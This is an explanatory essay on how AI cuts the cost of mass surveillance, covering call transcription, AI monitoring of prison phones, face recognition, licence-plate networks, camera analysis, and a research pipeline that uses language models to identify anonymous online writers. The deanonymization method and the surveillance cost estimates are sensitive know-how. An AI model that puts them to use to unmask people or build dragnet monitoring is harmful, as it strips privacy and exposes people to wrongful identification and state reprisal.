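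These prices are falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a fixed test of AI ability, has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

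Roodman (2026) explains in *The plunging price of thought* that the estimate rests on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. It tracks the cost of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed level of performance, so it doesn't mean that each year's best model costs a thirteenth of what the previous year's best did. None of the five benchmarks measures whether a model can follow a conversation full of slang and half-finished sentences. The rate also varies a good deal between benchmarks. Roodman and Bye find falls of 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold in mathematics, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.23-fold on another.

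The 13-fold figure is probably too high for reading telephone transcripts. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Models could already summarise a conversation in 2023, so this ability is old by the field's standards. A reader also objected in the article's comments that the cost of finished work includes retries, checks and the person who signs it off, and that those costs should fall much more slowly. The objection applies with some force to police work, where an unchecked answer could send officers to the wrong address.

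### Nine billion hours of talk

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in an essay quoted by Yank-Jacobs that sorting through bulk recordings used to be difficult, but that with AI "it could all be transcribed, interpreted, and triangulated". The prices above allow a rough estimate of the cost.

Suppose 100 million people each talk on the telephone for 15 minutes a day. That is 25 million hours a day, or 9.1 billion hours a year, spread over 36.5 billion conversations. It is nearly a hundred times the 93.7 million hours that Rev says it transcribed in 2025. (If the 100 million people mostly call one another, each conversation appears twice in the total, and the real amount of audio is closer to half.)

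| Task | Per hour | Per year | Per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human transcription at Rev's price | $119.40 | $1.09 trillion | $10,895 |
| An FBI agent listening once | $50 | $456 billion | $4,563 |
| OpenAI, live transcription | $1.02 | $9.3 billion | $93 |
| OpenAI, recorded audio | $0.27 | $2.5 billion | $25 |
| Microsoft, recorded audio | $0.10 | $913 million | $9.13 |
| Whisper Turbo, hosted by Groq | $0.04 | $367 million | $3.67 |
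| GPT-5 nano summarising the transcripts | $0.005 | $48 million | $0.48 |

Transcribing the calls of 100 million people with Microsoft's system and summarising them with the small model would cost about $961 million a year, or $9.61 a person. Human transcription alone would cost more than 1,100 times as much, and that excludes the cost of reading the transcripts. If all 1,735 court-ordered wiretaps in 2025 had cost the average, the police and their partners would have spent $161 million on them, about a sixth of the cost of the automated system.

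The human rows in the table describe work that people couldn't do in practice. Hearing everything once would take 3.5 million listeners, each working an FBI agent's 2,600 hours a year. Artificial Analysis measured Groq's version of Whisper transcribing about 400 seconds of audio every second. At that speed, 2,600 streams running around the clock would keep up if the audio arrived evenly through the day.

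Errors in the assumptions don't change the conclusion much. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the small model would add about $1.6 billion. If transcription cost five times Microsoft's price because the lines were bad, the total would still be under $5 billion. Further falls in the price of language models would hardly reduce the total, because reading is only a twentieth of the cost and transcription is nearly all the rest. But the estimate uses list prices for software and assumes that someone delivers the recordings.

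### Prison telephones

Telephone companies that serve American jails and prisons routinely record calls, and several now use software to go through the recordings. The Marshall Project (2025) dates this practice to 2017, when LEO Technologies began marketing Verus, a tool that uses Amazon's transcription service and flags keywords for staff. According to the company, dozens of county jails and state prisons in seven states had adopted it by 2021. Many of the large prison telephone companies have since made AI monitoring a standard part of their service.

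The sheriff of Suffolk County, New York, asked the federal government for $700,000 to buy such a system, calling it a key tool against gangs and violent crime. The Star's *‘Scary and chilling’: AI surveillance takes US prisons by storm* (2021) reports that the county jail went on to scan as many as 600,000 minutes of calls a month, on a much wider range of subjects. At least three states used Verus during the pandemic to search calls for mentions of coronavirus. Tracking an outbreak is a decent reason to want information, but a prison service probably wouldn't have hired a roomful of people to listen to calls for that purpose.

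LEO Technologies advertises Verus at $0.08 a minute for large volumes. Emails that journalists obtained through records requests, described in a report in the AI Incident Database, also give a cost of up to 8 cents. At that price, Suffolk's busiest months would have cost $48,000 each. Paying agents $50 an hour to listen to the same 10,000 hours would have cost $500,000, so Verus costs just under a tenth as much. That difference would narrowly meet Bankston and Soltani's tenfold test for a search. But the test would do little for prisoners, because American courts have given the authorities wide scope to monitor their calls. A county official told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news service, that all inmates receive notice.

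Eight cents a minute is $4.80 an hour, or 13 times Amazon's current list price for transcription. Some of the difference is presumably profit, and some pays for staff. Good Morning America reported that LEO places its own investigators inside the agencies it works for. They supply the software with local slang and key phrases, and they alert the police when something turns up. If monitoring every call in the example of 100 million people cost as much as monitoring prison calls, the annual bill would be $44 billion. This suggests that the $961 million figure is too low, but $44 billion is still less than a tenth of what human listeners would cost.

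Prisoners and their families may end up paying for the monitoring of their calls. In October 2025 federal regulators voted to raise the caps on prison call charges, from 6 to 11 cents a minute in state prisons, and Prison Phone Justice reports that the new policy lets companies pass on the cost of recording and monitoring. In Simmons's account, the police at least paid the administrative cost of surveillance. Here the people under surveillance could pay that too, which would give the agency even less reason to economise.

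Some of the errors that have come to light did not involve transcription. In New York City, mistakes by the jail authority and its telephone company, Securus, led to the release of privileged calls between people held on Rikers Island and their lawyers. The New York City Department of Investigation found that both had acted promptly to expose and correct the problem. Software that searches every recording it receives makes a misfiled call much easier to find. Critics quoted by The Marshall Project also worry about bias and about how little outsiders can learn about the way companies collect the data.

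LEO has since begun selling a version that identifies speakers by voice, partly to catch prisoners who use someone else's identification number. According to The Next Web's *A new AI listens to every prison call*, the company says qualified people review every finding. If so, the software narrows down what people listen to, but the reviewers still have to be paid.

### What stays expensive

Prisons are unusual because one company carries every call and the callers have no alternative. Outside, an agency has to obtain the audio, and tapping individual lines is expensive at scale. At Verizon's reported wiretap charges, a year's tap on one line would cost $6,275, and taps on 100 million lines would cost about $630 billion, hundreds of times the cost of transcribing and summarising the calls. A government could avoid those charges by ordering the carriers to hand over everything, but cheaper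 software would not give it the legal power or political nerve it would need to do so.

Encryption is a harder obstacle. In 2025, officials encountered encrypted communications in 525 state and federal wiretaps and couldn't decipher the messages in 486 of them, according to U.S. Courts. Transcription at ten cents an hour doesn't help when officials can't decipher what they intercept. Police can sometimes read the messages by breaking into the phone itself, but they have to break into each device separately.

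These obstacles may explain why cheap transcription hasn't led to more wiretaps. Judges authorised 4,148 in 2015 and 58% fewer in 2025, even though automatic transcription became far better and cheaper. Part of the latest drop occurred because the Drug Enforcement Administration had cleared a backlog of cases in 2024, after which its count fell from 1,157 to 416. Still, if wages had been the main limit on court-ordered wiretaps, the number should have risen. For this kind of surveillance, the need for a warrant and a usable signal seems to matter more than the cost of listening.

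The remaining cost is checking, which grows with the amount of material. If the machines flag one in a thousand of the 36.5 billion conversations and agents listen to each flagged one in full, the checking takes 9.1 million hours, or about 3,500 agents working full time, and costs $456 million. If the machines flag one in a hundred, many of them presumably false alarms, it costs $4.6 billion, nearly five times what the agency paid to have everything transcribed and summarised. An agency can save this money by acting on the flags without checking them, but then the people wrongly flagged suffer the consequences.

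## What it costs to identify and track people

The police can usually identify a caller from the telephone account, but identifying a face in a crowd or the author of an unsigned post online used to take a detective, a witness who recognised the person, or luck.

### Faces

Face recognition software finds the face in a picture, crops it and passes it to a neural network, which turns it into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Nobody decides what each number stands for. During training the network sees many photographs of the same people, and it adjusts until two pictures of one person produce similar lists and pictures of different people don't. To name a stranger, the software compares the vector of the new picture, called the probe, with the stored vectors of people whose names it has, called the gallery. A common measure of the difference between two vectors a and b is the cosine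 distance:

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The distance is zero when the vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), an experiment with synthetic faces, the software returned every gallery image within a set distance of the probe, so a search can return several people or none.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests these systems and reports two error rates. The false negative rate is how often a search misses someone who is in the gallery. The false positive rate is how often a search for someone who isn't in the gallery returns a match. A stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate. False positives also become more likely as the gallery grows. If two different people have a small chance p of matching, a search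 through N people produces a false match with probability of roughly N × p. To keep false matches to one search in a thousand with 12 million people in the gallery, the software must confuse two strangers no more than about once in 12 billion comparisons.

The best systems come close to this on good photographs. In the July 2024 round, software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a false positive rate of 0.001, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced that it came first in the August 2026 round in searches of a 12-million-person mugshot gallery. It also reported over 40% fewer errors on border photographs than its 2025 entry, but didn't publish the error rates.

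By 2019, face recognition software already had little room to improve on frontal portraits. NIST reported that year that the best software failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches of a database of 12 million people. It attributed most of the remaining errors to ageing, facial injuries and poor images. For at least 5% of images, the software often ranked the right person first, but with a score too low to distinguish true matches from false ones.

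Searching costs almost nothing. ROC (2025), an American supplier, reports that its software searched 12 million records in 1.45 seconds on modest hardware in NIST's tests. At that speed, if a suitable computer cost $10 an hour to rent, each search would cost less than half a cent. This excludes the cost of the software licence and the gallery, but governments already hold passport, driving licence and custody photographs.

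Faces are harder to identify in surveillance footage than in mugshots, and a person usually has to check the results. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) describes the usual American procedure, in which the software produces a list of candidates and an examiner picks one as an investigative lead or rejects them all. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) finds that the quality of the probe image has more effect than the make-up of the gallery on whether software can tell that a person is absent. It also finds that no single threshold suits every quality of image, so a department can't choose one threshold and use it for all footage. Those tests used good photographs that the researchers had degraded artificially, so the software probably does worse on real footage, where people turn their heads and wear hats.

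A bigger gallery can also mislead the people who check the software's matches. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) searched galleries of 500, 5,000 or 24,000 images for someone who was not in them, and put the software's top match into a photo line-up. With larger galleries, witnesses made more wrong identifications and were more confident in them. This makes sense, because a larger gallery is more likely to contain a stranger who looks very like the culprit. Cheap searching encourages the police to use large galleries, which can make mistakes harder to catch.

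### Three million faces in London

London's Metropolitan Police use live face recognition to compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) credits the system with 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts, a rate of 0.0003%. If each arrest followed a correct alert, no more than about 1% of alerts were false.

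Those are good results, and much better than early critics of the technology expected. But the false alarm rate doesn't count wanted people who walked past without triggering an alert, and nobody knows how many there were. Most of the people scanned were of no interest to the police. In calendar year 2025, the cameras scanned 3.5 million faces for 1,010 arrests, or nearly 3,500 per arrest, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*.

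Eight of the ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The police said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were black. Chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time if half of them were black, but only about once in 2,400 trials if a quarter were. The make-up of the watchlist could also matter, since the system is more likely to confuse people who look alike.

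The police have since reduced the labour involved. In Croydon, in south London, they replaced the usual camera vans with fixed cameras on lampposts for six months, though officers still had to be nearby to stop people. The pilot produced 173 arrests, one for every 35 minutes of operation, according to UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders*. The cameras scanned 470,000 people and gave one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. Together, these figures imply about 101 hours of use and around 4,700 faces checked an hour.

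Results depend heavily on where the cameras are. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at busy London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology, but the figures come from the police. In Croydon the system deletes the images of people who don't match, so it checks people at one place and time and leaves no record of where everyone else went.

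### Anonymous writers

People who post under invented names can still reveal who they are through what they write. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could infer personal traits such as location, income and sex from real users' comments on Reddit, a discussion site. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and using it cost about a hundredth as much as human labelling. The clues can be slight. For example, a commuter who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers turn right from the left-hand lane.

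In 2023, someone still had to find the person who fitted a list of traits. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) automated that step too, in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. So that they could check the results, they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, summarised what was left, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the users (67%). When it gave a name, it was right 90% of the time.

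Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or $1.50 to $6 per correct name. The researchers estimate that the same work could take a human investigator hours. At the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani used for an FBI agent, three hours would cost $150.

The Hacker News result makes the method look better than it is, because people who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying very hard to hide, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. The agent did less well with Reddit users who had asked for career advice, naming 9 of 36. It also named 9 of 33 scientists whose interviews about their work Anthropic had published with some details removed, and got two others wrong. Tianshi Li had earlier identified 6 of 24 scientists from the same set of interviews. Nobody could fully verify either result, because the scientists really were anonymous.

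To measure larger searches, the researchers built a four-step system. A model extracts revealing details from each person's posts. The system turns those details into vectors, as face recognition does with faces, and finds the closest candidates. A stronger model picks the most likely match from this shortlist. The system then scores its confidence in the match, so that it can give no answer when the score is too low. The researchers had it match 987 LinkedIn profiles to a pool of 89,000 Hacker News users. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of its answers were correct, it found 45.1% of the people. The best older method, which compares attributes such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1%.

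People who reveal less are much harder to match. In a test on Reddit users who discussed films in different forums, the system found only 8.5% of them with 90% of its answers correct. The figure was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

Accuracy falls slowly as the pool of candidates grows. For the LinkedIn test, Lermen and colleagues fit this line to their results, with 90% of answers correct and N candidates:

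share found (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log<sub>10</sub>(N)

Each tenfold increase in the pool therefore lowers the figure by about nine percentage points. The line gives 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million, but the largest pool tested had 89,000, so the 27% is an extrapolation far beyond the tested range.

All this assumes that the person is in the pool. When a police force looks for a few activists among the users of a large website, most users won't be. Suppose it checks a million accounts against a list of known activists, and only 1,000 belong to people on the list. A system that finds half of them, and wrongly names someone for one in a thousand of the other accounts, would produce 500 correct names and 999 wrong ones. The force could require more confidence before accepting a name. The researchers estimate that the system could still find about 9% of the matches with 90%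 of its answers correct, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. A government that wants to frighten people may need only a few correct names, and may not care much about the wrong ones.

Lermen and colleagues think a skilled investigator could find anything the models can. They attribute the threat to lower cost, as defenders of the claim would. But the cost of an investigation had protected anonymous writers, who relied on nobody thinking them worth several hours of work. This was a structural limit of the kind Surden described, and most of them were reasonable to rely on it.

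### Vehicles and phones

Plate readers show where drivers go, which identifying someone once does not. These cameras record the number plate of each passing vehicle, with the time and place, in a searchable database. The largest American supplier is Flock Safety. Seets (2026), in *What We Know*, puts its network at more than 100,000 cameras. Opponents of the company counted 123,638 in service (DeFlock The USA, *Flock’s Camera Count Was Roughly Right*, 2026).

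Sacra's investor profile *Flock Safety* puts the price of a Flock camera at $2,400 a year plus $350 for installation, about a tenth of what older systems cost. A wiki article also titled *Flock Safety* cites a 2025 Forbes report that puts the price at $3,000 to $3,500. Posting an FBI agent at the roadside day and night at $50 an hour would cost $438,000 a year, at least 125 times as much as a camera, and the agent would miss some license plates.

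The network makes about 20 billion scans a month, according to DeFlock The USA's *20 Billion Scans a Month* (2026). At Sacra's price, 123,638 cameras cost $297 million a year, so each scan costs about an eighth of a cent. At $3,500 a camera, each scan would cost just under a fifth of a cent. The United States has somewhat under 300 million registered vehicles, so the cameras record the average vehicle around 70 times a month. That average includes both cars that cross a city full of cameras every day and cars that hardly ever pass one.

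Police can also search for a car without knowing its plate. Flock's software builds what the company calls a "vehicle fingerprint" from a car's make, model, colour, bumper stickers and damage. Police can look for a blue pickup with a dented door, or for cars with a particular political sticker. Norfolk, Virginia, had 172 of Flock's cameras and planned 65 more when residents sued over them. The city's police chief said it was "difficult to drive anywhere of any distance without running into a camera somewhere" (Smalley, *Lawsuit against automatic license plate reader cameras can move forward, judge says*).

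Sharing data lowers the cost further. Older plate readers mounted on patrol cars served the force that owned them, but Flock gives distant agencies access to the data, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Mountain View, California, had 30 cameras, which would cost about $72,000 a year at Sacra's price. A document from the City of Berkeley (2026) reports that a statewide search setting had been on for 29 of them since they were installed, without the city's knowledge. More than 250 other Californian agencies made about 600,000 unauthorised searches in just over a year, without having to put up any cameras in Mountain View. Most of these searches probably had nothing to do with the city, since one statewide search covers many cities' cameras. In Columbus, Ohio, an audit found over 15,000 immigration-related searches of the city's data since 2024, according to Capital Analytics Associates'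 *Flock cameras, public safety and use of AI*.

The City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* puts the cost of the cameras at about $75,000 a year and says they helped clear 244 cases and recover 154 stolen vehicles between January 2025 and mid-July 2026. That is about $470 in camera fees per cleared case, excluding detectives' time. The city notes that some of its answers come from Flock, and the figures don't show how many of the cases the police would have solved without the cameras.

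Phones reveal more than number plates because people carry them indoors. Many apps pass a phone's location to advertising companies, and brokers collect and resell it. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that one such company, Fog Data Science, sold police a tool for searching the movements of 250 million mobile devices, with subscriptions from $7,500 a year. At Sprint's old price of $30 a month, the same sum would have tracked about 21 phones for a year. Sprint, however, could find a named customer's phone at any moment. Fog's records had gaps whenever an app wasn't reporting, and they listed an advertising number instead of a name, though it isn't hard to identify the owner of a device that spends most nights at one house.

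### A hundred million cameras

Most cameras, unlike plate readers, only record, and hardly anyone watches the footage. Language models that handle images can now describe it. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union puts the cost at roughly 10 cents per hour of video. He also cites the programmer Simon Willison, who calculated that Google's Gemini model could analyse all 68,000 pictures in his photo library for $1.68.

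In a March 2026 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated the cost of using AI to process footage from every camera in the United States. He assumed 100 million cameras, one frame per camera every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and a price of $0.10 per million tokens. Each camera would then produce 3.15 million frames a year, or 3.15 billion tokens, which would cost about $315 to process. Processing the footage from all 100 million cameras would cost $31.5 billion a year.

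Paying people to watch the same cameras day and night would cost nearly $44 trillion a year with one agent per camera, more than the American economy produces. With each agent watching 20 screens, it would still cost $2.2 trillion.

Patel's inputs are round numbers, and changing them one at a time moves the total a good deal.

| Assumption changed | Per camera per year | All cameras per year |
|---|---|---|
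| None (Patel's estimate) | $315 | $31.5 billion |
| 70 million cameras | $315 | $22.1 billion |
| One frame a second | $3,154 | $315 billion |
| One frame a minute | $53 | $5.3 billion |
| 67 tokens a frame | $21 | $2.1 billion |
| $0.15 per million tokens | $473 | $47.3 billion |
| Analysis only 20% of the time | $63 | $6.3 billion |

The lower camera count, about 70 million in 2018, comes from a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the government, which *I want the deal that the US government got* quotes. There are surely more now, so Patel's figure is reasonable.

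The frame rate matters more. In the ten seconds between frames, a person can walk through a doorway and out of view, or hand over a package. One frame a second would capture most of this but cost ten times as much. One frame a minute would be enough to count the people at a demonstration.

Using fewer tokens per frame could lower the cost again. A developer who writes as 4g (2025) calculated that Gemini uses 240,000 tokens for an hour of silent video at low resolution, or about 67 a frame at one frame a second, and 800,000 at high resolution. At the $0.15 per million tokens he used, the low-resolution hour costs 3.6 cents. Patel's assumptions give the same hourly cost, but with fewer and more detailed frames. A low-resolution frame may show enough detail to notice a fight but not to read a badge.

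The same developer was planning a system for shops and assumed that customers would be in view only 20% of the time. Simple motion detection can discard the rest of the footage before it reaches a language model. Many cameras point at empty car parks all night, so this is probably the easiest way for a national system to save money.

The sum leaves out the cost of the text a model has to write about each frame. Twenty tokens of description per frame, at the $0.40 per million that GPT-5 nano's output cost, would add $25 a camera, or $2.5 billion in all, which hardly changes the total.

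However, a description such as "A man in a red jacket enters a pharmacy" becomes surveillance of a particular man only when something supplies his name, and face recognition works badly on images from cameras mounted high on a wall. If one frame in ten contained a usable face and the system were as accurate as London's, it would still give about 95 million false alerts a year, or 260,000 a day. An agent could dismiss one from a desk in a few minutes, but a country could not send officers to all of them.

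Patel expects the cost of a given level of AI ability to fall tenfold each year, which would cut his $31.5 billion bill to $3.15 billion after one year and $315 million after two. Epoch AI's estimate of a 13-fold yearly fall for newer abilities would support him, but describing an ordinary scene is no longer a new ability, so the 4.7-fold yearly fall for older abilities is probably a better guide. At that rate, the bill would be $6.7 billion after one year and $1.4 billion after two. That is still a very fast fall, but it applies only to the cost of the model.

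The cost of bandwidth won't follow the same curve. If each frame is a 100-kilobyte image, a camera sends 315 gigabytes a year. An office with a good internet connection would barely notice, but a camera on a mobile network paying $1 a gigabyte would cost $315 a year, as much as Patel's entire bill for the model. Continuous video would use far more data. In an interview published by the cloud company Heroku, the speakers say most footage is redundant, so a system that moves all of it won't scale. The answer is to analyse images inside the camera and send only the results, but that replaces a data bill with a hardware bill. Millions of cameras would have to be replaced, and that doesn't happen every year.

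The cost of storage depends on what the state wants to keep. At about two cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, keeping 30 days of frames from every camera would cost around $620 million a year, and keeping a full year of frames would cost $7.6 billion. If model prices fell as fast as Patel expects, within two years it would cost more to store a month of frames than to process them with a model. The state could avoid nearly all of the storage cost by deleting the frames and keeping the text descriptions, since a year of text from all 100 million cameras would cost about $6 million to store. But nobody could then go back to the frames to check whether the man in the red jacket was the right man, or to look for something the descriptions left out.

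The cost of getting access to cameras is the least likely to fall tenfold a year, because shops, landlords and householders own most of them. If an official needed one hour to obtain each camera's feed, the labour would cost $5 billion, and many owners would refuse. A government would do better to approach the companies that store footage for many customers, since one contract or court order could give it access to thousands of cameras at once, much as one setting gave access to Mountain View's.

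## When a lower price changes what can be done

Falling prices alone don't refute the claim that AI only makes surveillance cheaper. Four tests can help to show whether something else has changed.

Four tests can be used to judge whether surveillance has changed in kind, and a system can pass one and fail another. The budget test is whether a state can now do something that no budget could have bought before. The suspicion test is whether the state collects the data first and finds its suspects afterwards. The escape test is whether coverage is so complete that nobody can avoid it. The cooperation test is whether the state no longer needs someone whose help it used to need, such as a listener who might refuse to listen.

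### How many people a budget covers

Suppose an agency spends its whole budget on watching people, and each person costs the same to watch. Then

share of people watched = min(1, B / (c × N))

where B is the annual budget, c is the cost of watching one person for a year, and N is the population. The cap of one is there because an agency can't watch more people than exist. The table applies the formula to a budget of $1 billion a year and the roughly 340 million people in the United States, using the police, carrier and software prices already described. The $3 system is hypothetical.

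| Method | Cost per person per year | People covered | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit in five cars, $275 an hour | $2.4 million | 415 | 0.0001% |
| Phone location at Sprint's old fee | $360 | 2.8 million | 0.8% |
| Transcribing and summarising phone calls | $9.61 | 104 million | 31% |
| A system costing $3 | $3 | 333 million | 98% |

At $3, the budget covers practically the whole country, and at $2.94 the share reaches one.

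Below the cap, a lower price has the same effect as a bigger budget. An agency that can follow 415 people could follow 830 if it halved the cost of following each person or doubled its funding. In this range, technology only makes surveillance cheaper.

For very large numbers of people, though, money can't substitute for technology. Following one person around the clock takes nearly seventeen agents, so following every American would take about 5.7 billion, or most of the people on Earth. Tracking everyone's movements therefore passes the budget test. Listening to everyone's calls is a closer case, because a determined enough government might just manage to hire 3.5 million listeners for every 100 million people.

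An agency that can afford to watch everyone also loses its reason to choose whom to watch. While money is short, following a harmless man for a year costs $2.4 million and leaves a real suspect unfollowed, so even an agency that cares nothing for the man's privacy has a reason to leave him alone. Once it can afford to watch everyone, watching him displaces nobody, and leaving him out saves only $3. Deciding whether he is worth watching would probably cost more than that, since $3 pays for less than four minutes of an agent's time at $50 an hour.

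Some agencies reach the cap for far less than $1 billion because someone else has paid to collect the data. Fog Data Science's cheapest subscription worked out to 0.003 cents per device per year, so a small police department could afford to search every device in the company's database.

Other kinds of surveillance are still well below the cap. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes an online platform that finds it too expensive to have a language model label everything its users see. The model labels about a million items a day, while users see billions. For the rest, the platform uses scores from cheaper software, calibrated against the model's labels. A state could similarly run a crude filter over everyone and use the better model only on whatever the filter picks out. Under the formula, everyone would count as watched, although the state would know very little about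 most of them.

### Searching the past

In a retrospective search, an agency looks up the past conduct of someone who was not a suspect when the data was recorded. Because the agency records everybody and keeps the records, it can become interested in a woman in June and look up where she was in March. It can also search without anyone in mind. Schneier gives the example of listing everyone who bought all the ingredients for a pressure cooker bomb in the past year. Another of his examples is finding phones that are close to a particular phone more often than usual, which may mean someone is following its owner.

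If an agency can't predict whom it will want to investigate, the chance that its archive already covers the right person equals the share of people watched. That chance is about one in 820,000 with 415 tails, about one in 120 at Sprint's fee, and a certainty at the cap. To find out from location records whether two people met, the agency usually needs records of both, and the chance of having both is roughly the square of the share watched. An archive covering half the population would include both people in a quarter of pairs, and one covering 90% would include both in 81%.

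Retrospective search passes the suspicion test by definition. It also passes the budget test, since no budget can pay for a tail in the past. AI did not create the practice, because old bank records like those in *Miller* already allowed it on a small scale, but AI extends it from records to content. In Schneier's examples, an investigator asks how discussion of a topic changed over the past month or, after someone has done something, whether anybody told them to do it. (*Chatrie* concerned a retrospective search of location records, and courts are still working out the limits.)

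Some mass systems fail the suspicion test. The face recognition cameras in Croydon start from a watchlist and keep no record of anyone else, while plate readers record every driver, so the police can choose a suspect later. The same camera could serve either purpose, depending on which records are kept.

### Staying out of view

Coverage that nobody can avoid is harder to find. R Street Institute's *Forget the Singularity* quotes an American police officer telling a woman that nobody could "get a breath of fresh air in or out of that place" unnoticed. The police had wrongly accused her of theft, so the cameras had evidently not shown them what really happened. The article also cites a Newsweek report that dozens of American cities and local governments have rejected such systems, cancelled contracts or switched cameras off. Drivers can still avoid plate readers in some places, and people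 can also avoid them by not driving.

The Chinese region of Xinjiang came much closer to complete coverage. In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked documents about the region's mass detention of Uighurs and other Muslim minorities. They describe the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that drew data from sources including checkpoints, cameras with face recognition, spyware on phones and package deliveries. The Chinese government called the documents fabricated, but experts who examined them judged them authentic.

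Even in Xinjiang, some people were hard to find. A bulletin from June 2017, published in English translation as Inkyfada's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019), reports that some people had moved away or were using someone else's identity papers, and that some phones were not registered in their users' real names. It calls people who are difficult to check "risks within risks" and orders officials to pursue them. The more people a system covers, the more a missing record stands out, so a state can make escape very risky before its coverage is complete.

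### From price to kind

The argument that a lower price can turn surveillance into a different kind of power starts from the fall in price, which few people dispute. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI has sharply reduced the cost and labour of sustaining large-scale surveillance.

The next premise is that cost used to determine how many people a state could watch. This is true of physically following people, but less so of wiretapping, which encryption and the need for a warrant also limit.

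If cost limited how many people the state could watch, it had to choose among them. The argument's premise most open to doubt is that having to choose made the state look for reasons. An agency short of money can choose its targets out of spite or prejudice, though it can't choose many. Still, a limited budget meant that the agency needed someone in mind before it started watching.

The last premise is that once an agency can afford to cover everyone, it can collect records first and choose its targets later. It can then run searches that work only if nearly everyone is in the records, and being uninteresting no longer protects people. So a fall in price, though only a change of degree, can create a new kind of power. That power can still be good. It can let the police find a kidnapper's car in last night's records, for example, and few people would want to give that up.

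### The missing line

One objection is that no sharp line separates a difference in degree from a difference in kind. Coverage can rise from 0.8% to 31% to 98% without any single step seeming to change its nature. Justice Alito ran into this problem in *Jones*, where he didn't specify how long police could track a car before the tracking became a search.

The objection is correct, but it proves less than it seems to, because many real differences have no sharp boundary. Some men are bald, even though nobody can name the hair whose loss made them so. The same reasoning also causes trouble for defenders of the claim. If no single step matters, and following one car is acceptable, then following every car must be acceptable. During the oral argument in *Jones*, which Bankston and Soltani quote, Justice Stephen Breyer worried that a government victory would leave nothing to stop round-the-clock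 monitoring of every citizen's public movements. Chief Justice John Roberts asked the government's lawyer whether the government could also put a GPS device on the justices' own cars for a month without it counting as a search.

The tests move the argument from the size of the saving to what the state can do with it, which is easier to settle with evidence. They don't remove the vagueness, though. The difference between 97% and 100% coverage hardly matters for most purposes, and a system that people can avoid only by giving up their phones is hard to classify.

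### Acting on the results

Another objection is that cheaper surveillance only moves the bottleneck. An agency that used to have too few listeners will now have too few officers to make arrests, so it won't act on most of what it learns.

Agencies have collected more than they could use. Secret British documents published by The Intercept (2016) describe PRESTON, a programme that intercepted the communications of people named in warrants. In one six-month period it gathered more than 5 million calls, messages and other items, and nobody looked at 97% of them. A 2010 report warned that MI5, the domestic security service, could collect "significantly more than it is able to exploit fully", and might miss life-saving intelligence as a result. American documents in The Intercept's *NSA officials privately criticize collect it all surveillance* (2015) suggest that analysts at the National Security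 Agency also had more data than they could handle.

AI removes much of that bottleneck. If all 4.85 million unread items had been 15-minute phone calls, transcribing and summarising them would cost less than $130,000 at Microsoft's and OpenAI's prices. The objection then depends on what happens after the items are read.

OpenAI uses automated systems to flag ChatGPT conversations that may involve threats of violence, and people then review them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that software may miss intent or nuance. The company made just over 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). That is very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

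A shortage of staff doesn't explain every case of inaction, however. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told the Canadian government that the company's system had detected the account of the future Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025. After a reviewer looked at the account, OpenAI closed it but did not tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent plan. O'Leary added that the company would have reported the account under its newer rules. The limit in that case was the threshold for reporting, which a company or a government can change quickly.

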